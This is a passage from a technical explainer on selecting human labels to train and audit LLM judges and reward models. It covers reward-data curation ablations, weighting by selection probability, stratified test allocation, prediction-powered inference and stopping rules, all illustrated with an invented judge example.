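In a second stage, Liu and colleagues processed the rest of the 40 million pairs without new human verdicts. They kept a pair if its existing verdict matched that of the best reward model from the loop. Otherwise, they used the language models to judge the pair, again with human-verified examples in the prompt. They also trained a separate reward model only on the human-verified pairs. They selected pairs whose existing verdict matched this model's verdict and that of either the language models or the best reward model.

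Human checkers agreed with 86% of the sampled verdicts that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. The whole process left 26 million pairs, at least 25 million of which must have come from the second stage, since the loop covered fewer than a million.

The second stage is almost the reverse of targeted labelling, because it readily keeps pairs on which the reward model already gives the expected verdict. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters. Most of its training pairs did not come from error-driven retrieval, so this result can't show how much that retrieval contributed.

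### What the ablations isolate

Liu and colleagues removed or changed parts of their method to measure each part's effect. They ran this ablation on the first round of the loop, using pairs drawn at random from the unverified pool. Filtering these pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which they say could be due to chance. Adding similar human-verified examples to the prompts raised it by a further 0.9 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model.

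They attribute the 0.9 points to "adaptive retrieval", a term they also use for searching near the reward model's errors. But the retrieval tested here only finds examples for the labelling prompt. The pairs to be labelled came from the same random draw, so the result is evidence that better prompts produce better labels. This comparison does not show whether pairs chosen near the reward model's errors are more useful than random ones.

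A second ablation gave annotators different amounts of help. The starting model scored 71.0. Verdicts based only on the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4, adding the attributes raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search and other tools raised it to 74.2. Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and earlier reward models trained on those subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be due to the choice of subset, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

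Another comparison followed the reward model through all eight rounds:

| Training data | Start | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with their original verdicts | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by the reward model and language models, without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their verdicts reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

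The versions with and without human guidance filtered the same accumulated pairs, so the difference of 4.8 points after round 8 is good evidence that human guidance improves the result. The difference probably has little to do with the quantity of data, since 12 million uncurated pairs helped so little. In the last row, however, the reversed pairs both improve the labels and add training examples, so the separate effects of these two changes are unclear.

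None of these comparisons isolates the effect of how the pairs were chosen. To measure it, researchers would need to retrieve one batch of pairs near the reward model's errors and draw another of equal size at random. They would then label both batches using the same prompts and human-verified examples, train a reward model on each, and compare the two models on held-out data.

### Comparing the two programmes

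OpenAI's experiment is the better evidence for selection, because it compared selected and random texts using the same starting data and nearly the same number of labels. It also measured accuracy on production traffic, which the classifier had to assess. Its main weaknesses are that it ran each method only once and had few violations in the rarest categories.

Skywork's results say less about coverage than about the value of improving labels, especially where an existing dataset is large but unreliable. Information-seeking and coding requests make up 73% of its pairs and role-playing only 0.37%, and its seven benchmarks don't represent the traffic of any particular product. A company building a judge for role-playing could not tell from the average score whether the reward model had been trained on enough role-playing examples.

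A team with a few hundred labels can borrow from both programmes. OpenAI's three streams require only a classifier's scores, and a random stream of equal size provides a control. Skywork's retrieval rule is a simple way to search near known errors, but its advantage over random selection is untested. The invented judge's developers could use the rule to find neighbours of the 12 document errors, then have people label those neighbours and an equal number of randomly chosen document answers for comparison.

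## Testing whether the new labels closed the gap

After each batch, developers need to know how accurate the retrained judge is on the outputs it will assess in use. They can't measure this on the batch they have just had labelled, because they chose many of its outputs for being difficult. Suppose that before retraining, the invented judge is right on 60% of the 70 document answers in its planned batch of 200, 50% of the 50 outputs that resemble invented sources, 55% of the 40 uncertain outputs and 83.5% of the 40 random ones. Its accuracy is then 61% on the batch but 83.5% on the pool. After retraining, the batch figure would probably be too high, because the judge has now trained on those outputs.

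Labelling only the outputs that a judge rejects hides the invalid ones it accepts. Suppose the judge rejects 3,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the pool, and 2,340 of those 3,000 are invalid. Annotators who check only the rejections will find that 78% of them are correct. But if the pool contains about 3,333 invalid outputs, as estimated earlier, the judge has also accepted nearly 1,000 invalid outputs that the annotators will never read. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation. It multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but does not add the missed harms.

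The simplest remedy is a random audit sample, which developers draw from the pool before selecting any training data. Annotators label it without seeing the judge's verdicts. With 300 labels and an accuracy of 83.5%, the 95% margin of error is 4.2 percentage points.

### Weighting by selection probability

Developers can also correct for selection if they record how likely each output was to be picked. Let π_i be that probability for output i, and let e_i be 1 if the judge's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a pool of N outputs,

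estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ e_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the labelled outputs. An output with a 1 in 10 chance of selection stands for ten outputs in the pool. For example:

| | Uncertain verdicts | Confident verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in pool | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Labelled at random | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Selection probability | 0.1 | 0.01 | |
| Errors found | 80 | 8 | 88 |
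| Errors after weighting | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |

The unweighted error rate is 31%. The weighted rate is 16%, close to the true 16.5%, but its margin of error is about 5.4 points, compared with 4.3 points for 280 labels drawn at random. Eight errors account for half of the weighted estimate. A selection rule that is good at finding errors can therefore be a poor way to measure how common they are.

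If several rules select outputs for one batch, developers need to know each output's total chance of selection. In the planned batch of 200, a document answer could enter through the quota (70 of 2,000) or the random draw (40 of 10,000), for a total chance of about 3.9%. Most of the confident maths answers could enter only through the random draw, so each one selected that way has a weight of 250.

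Many selection rules pick one output at a time and never pick the same one twice. Later picks then represent only the outputs that are still unlabelled, so ordinary weighting gives a biased estimate. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solve this by adding the losses that annotators have already revealed. If q_m is the probability of picking the chosen output at step m, and L_m is the judge's loss on it (here 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one), then

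estimate at step m = L_m / (N × q_m) + (1/N) × Σ earlier losses

Averaged over every output that the rule could pick next, the first term equals the total loss on the unlabelled outputs divided by N. Adding the second term gives the average loss on the whole pool, so the estimate is unbiased at every step. A plain average of these estimates gives early picks too much weight, however. The version that Farquhar and colleagues recommend evens this out by giving each of the M labelled losses the weight

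v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

and averaging the results. If every remaining output is equally likely to be picked, all the weights are 1. With N = 10,000 and M = 200, a first pick that was ten times as likely as under random sampling gets a weight of 0.12. One that was a tenth as likely gets 9.8.

#### Zero and tiny probabilities

Weighting cannot correct for outputs that the selection rule never picks. Suppose annotators in the example above label only uncertain verdicts. The unweighted error rate would be 40%, which is far too high. The weighted rate would be 800/10,000, or 8%, which is too low because it omits all errors among the confident verdicts. Rules that always pick the highest-scoring outputs have this problem.

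Tiny selection probabilities are almost as bad. Suppose each of the 8,000 confident verdicts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected, and 850 of them are wrong. About 92% of the time, annotators would find none of those errors and the estimate would again be around 8%. Otherwise, each error they found would add 100 percentage points to the estimate. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but no single estimate would be usable.

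Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking uniformly at random with some fixed probability and following the selection rule otherwise. If a fifth of picks are uniform, no weight can exceed 5.

#### Choosing outputs for a test

Developers who select outputs for testing need a different rule from the ones used for training. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) pick outputs in proportion to their expected loss. When estimating a judge's accuracy, the expected loss is the chance that the judge's verdict is wrong. Ambiguous outputs often waste training labels, but they matter in testing because the judge will make errors on them in use.

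The method needs a second model to predict those errors. Kossen and colleagues used an ensemble and matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on two image datasets and about half on a harder one. In one experiment with only 250 training images, they used the tested model's own uncertainty instead, and the estimates were worse than with random sampling. The model was probably overconfident, so sampling by its uncertainty rarely picked its confident mistakes. The experiments used image classifiers and simulated data, so the savings may not carry over to language-model judges.

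Developers may not need the weights in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved linear regression, but Bayesian neural networks on image data performed about the same or slightly worse with it. They suggest that over-representing hard examples partly offsets overfitting. They recommend the weights for evaluation, where over-representing hard examples has no such benefit.

### Dividing test labels between strata

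An audit sample can also have a fixed number of labels in each stratum. Overall accuracy is again the average of the stratum accuracies, weighted by their shares of the pool. If stratum h has a share W_h and a measured accuracy a_h, then

variance of the average ≈ Σ W_h² × s_h² / n_h

where n_h is the number of test labels in the stratum and s_h = √(a_h(1 − a_h)) is the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong verdict. Neyman allocation minimises this variance for a total of n labels:

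n_h = n × W_h s_h / Σ W_j s_j

For the invented judge, W × s is 0.136 for maths, 0.107 for code and 0.098 for document questions. Of 300 labels, about 119 should go to maths, 94 to code and 86 to document questions (rounding leaves one over). The table compares this with other ways of dividing them:

| Allocation | Maths | Code | Document questions | Margin, whole pool | Margin, document questions |
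|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 150 | 90 | 60 | 4.0 points | 12.4 points |
| Neyman | 119 | 94 | 86 | 3.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.9 points | 9.6 points |

The choice of allocation hardly affects the whole-pool figure. Equal allocation is better for testing whether new document labels helped.

Neyman allocation also depends on accuracies that developers don't yet know. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested a version that used automatic scores to predict where human verdicts would vary. They used it to estimate how often question-answering systems gave answers supported by their sources. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error fell for 13 of 19 systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rule gave a group of answers 5 labels instead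 of 25 because the automatic scores rated them as almost certainly supported, although people accepted only 77% of them.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within groups of similar scores. On their preference datasets, sampling without these groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. But using too many groups can be a problem. In one dataset with 100 labels and 40 groups, 30 of the groups received only two labels each, and using fewer groups worked better.

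#### Rare, high-stakes strata

Neyman allocation treats every wrong verdict as equally harmful. Suppose document questions about medication doses make up 1% of the pool and the judge is right on 70% of them. The formula gives this stratum about 4 of the 300 labels, too few to estimate the judge's accuracy on them. To estimate expected harm, developers can multiply W_h × s_h by the harm an error in that stratum does. If an error on a dose does 50 times as much harm as any other, the stratum gets about 120 labels.

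A fixed minimum number of test labels is easier to defend when people can't agree on how much an error matters. Getting the margin of error for the medication questions to 10 points takes about 81 labels, and using them there widens the margin for the whole pool only from 3.9 to about 4.5 points. As with quotas for training labels, developers can reserve test labels for answers that cite a source, but not for answers with invented sources.

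### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

A judge's verdicts can't reveal its own error rate without human labels to check them against. They can help to estimate a different quantity, which is the share of the assessed system's outputs that are valid. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version:

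valid share = judge's valid share on the pool − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the audit sample

A verdict counts as 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. The invented judge accepts 7,000 of the 10,000 outputs, or 70%. In a random audit sample of 300, it wrongly accepts 30 outputs and wrongly rejects 20. The correction subtracts (30 − 20)/300, or 3.3 points, so the estimated share of valid outputs is 66.7%.

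This estimate has a margin of error of 4.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the human labels alone. A judge with 95% accuracy would reduce the margin to about 2.7 points, and one that was wrong a third of the time would widen it beyond 5.3. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a related correction gives lower variance than human-only evaluation when the judge is accurate enough.

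Developers can keep a less accurate judge from making the estimate worse by giving its verdicts less weight. The best weight is roughly the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For the invented judge, this is about 0.64, which lowers the margin to 4.2 points. But fitting the weight to a small sample adds noise.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction separately in each stratum. This helps when a judge is too lenient on one task and too strict on another. On Seahorse, a dataset of rated summaries, 300 human ratings with this method were about as informative as 600 without a judge. The method's confidence intervals are guaranteed only for large samples. When Liu and colleagues divided outputs into ten groups by score,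 even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5.3%.

#### Doubly robust estimation

If outputs had unequal chances of selection, developers can combine the judge's verdicts with inverse-probability weights:

valid share = (1/N) × [Σ f_i over the pool + Σ (y_i − f_i) / π_i over the labelled outputs]

Here f_i is the human verdict predicted from the judge's, and y_i is the actual human verdict. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it remains valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Developers who choose the probabilities know them exactly, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, though very small probabilities are still a problem.

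Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this estimator to calculate how many human reviews a study needs. A language model rates all N outputs, and people rate a random share π of them. Kim then asks which combinations match the precision of n* human ratings used alone:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − π)/π × (1 − R²)]

R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions. With R² = 0.70 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human reviews give an estimate as precise as 200 would without a model. Adding more model ratings would barely reduce the number of human reviews needed, which can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without a model. Here that minimum is 60. The invented judge is right 83.5% of the time, but its R² is only about 0.39. By this formula, its 300 audit labels give about the same precision as 480 labels would without the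 judge.

Kim also varies the share of outputs that people review. In one example, half of 1,000 outputs have an R² of 0.8 and the other half 0.3. Matching 200 human ratings takes at least 94 reviews, with 33 in the more predictable half and 61 in the other. Reviewing both halves at the same rate would take about 101 by the same formula. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, when the two R² values are 0.8 and 0.1.

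These results are calculations, not tests on a dataset, and they depend on an R² from a pilot study. If the true R² in the first example were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 reviews would be worth about 126 ratings instead of 200. Kim also assumes the human ratings are correct and doesn't cover unreliable raters.

### Comparing targeted and random labels

To separate the effect of targeting from that of extra training data, developers need a second judge trained on equally many random labels:

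1. Set aside the audit sample and write down which stratum the new labels are meant to improve.
2. Draw a targeted batch and a random batch of the same size from the rest of the pool.
3. Mix the batches before labelling, so that annotators don't know which output belongs to which.
4. Train one judge on the original labelled set plus the targeted batch and another on the original set plus the random batch. Use the same base model and training settings for both, and repeat with several random seeds.
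5. Score both judges on the same audit sample, separately for the target stratum, the other strata and the whole pool.

For the invented judge, the accuracies might be:

| Training set | Document questions | Maths | Code | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 600 | 60% | 92% | 85% | 83.5% |
| 200 random labels added | 66% | 93% | 87% | 85.8% |
| 200 targeted labels added | 75% | 91% | 86% | 86.3% |

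Targeted labels raised accuracy on document questions by 15 points, but random labels raised it by 6, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the benefit of targeting. The targeted batch did slightly worse than the random one on maths and code, so its advantage over the whole pool is only half a point. Developers who care only about average accuracy would have little reason to target. If document questions matter more, the 9-point advantage on them may be worth the small loss on maths and code.

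The test has to be large enough to detect these differences. Both judges assess the same outputs, so only those where exactly one is right affect the result. If the targeted judge alone is right on b of n outputs and the other judge alone is right on c, then

difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 100 document answers give b = 15 and c = 6, the difference is 9 points with a 95% interval from about 0 to 18, so even a gain this large is barely distinguishable from chance. If exactly one of the two judges is right on 10% of the pool, measuring a half-point difference to within half a point would take more than 15,000 test labels.

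Developers should also compare wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A targeted batch often contains more invalid outputs than the pool, which can make the judge reject more outputs of every kind. It would then catch more document errors without having learned to recognise them, and changing the threshold might have had the same effect.

The test outputs should be a random sample of the whole target stratum. If developers tested only on outputs similar to the known invented sources, they would not learn how well the judge handles examples their search missed. Labelling time also matters, because a document answer may take three times as long to check as a maths answer. In that case, a comparison with equal hours of labelling is fairer than one with equal numbers of labels.

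### When to stop labelling

The most useful stopping rule sets a required accuracy for each stratum and ends labelling when the lower end of each stratum's confidence interval is above that requirement. If the invented judge must be right on 80% of document questions, it needs to get at least 88 of 100 test answers right. A team that can't collect enough test labels to meet this rule doesn't know whether the judge is good enough.

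Another rule is to stop labelling when accuracy levels off, for instance when two batches in a row each add less than 2 percentage points. On 100 test outputs, 2 points is two verdicts, so chance alone can trigger the rule. A real plateau may also mean the new labels are the wrong kind, or the judge lacks information it needs.

A run without errors is a weak reason to stop. If the judge makes no errors on n random outputs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. After 100 outputs without an error, the rate could therefore still be about 3%, or 300 wrong verdicts in a pool of 10,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without an error. A run without errors is also weak evidence about rare kinds of output, since a sample of 100 may not include any.

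Repeated checks weaken the guarantee further. A judge with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 100 random outputs. If developers draw a new sample after each of ten batches and stop at the first one without errors, a judge whose error rate stayed at 3% would have a 39% chance of passing. If they instead plan for ten checks and allow a 0.5% chance of a false pass at each, they need 174 outputs per check instead of 100.

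If developers use the same audit sample after every batch and keep whichever version of the judge scores best on it, that score will tend to be too high. They can use one sample to guide the work and keep another untouched for the final test. Reusing pilot labels can cause a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues used them both to divide the remaining budget and to calculate the final estimate, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

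### When to repeat the audit

If the mix of tasks changes but the outputs within each task stay the same, developers can reweight the accuracies they already have. Suppose document questions grow from 20% to 35% of traffic, while maths falls to 40% and code to 25%. The expected accuracy of the original judge in the invented example would then drop from 83.5% to about 79%.

A new version of the assessed model requires new test labels because it may make different errors on the same questions. A new product or language also requires them, as does a change to the filters that decide which outputs reach the judge. If the criteria for a valid output change, annotators need to recheck the audit sample under the new criteria. Retraining the judge doesn't require new test labels if the audit outputs have stayed out of training and selection and the pool hasn't changed.

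To check for unannounced changes, developers can rerun the classifier two-sample test on recent traffic with little effort, but it may miss subtle new errors. A small scheduled audit can catch some of these. Fifty random labels a month give a margin of error of about 10 points, enough to detect only a large drop in accuracy. Pooling four months of labels reduces the margin to about 5 points, but it also averages any drop in the latest month with the three months before it.
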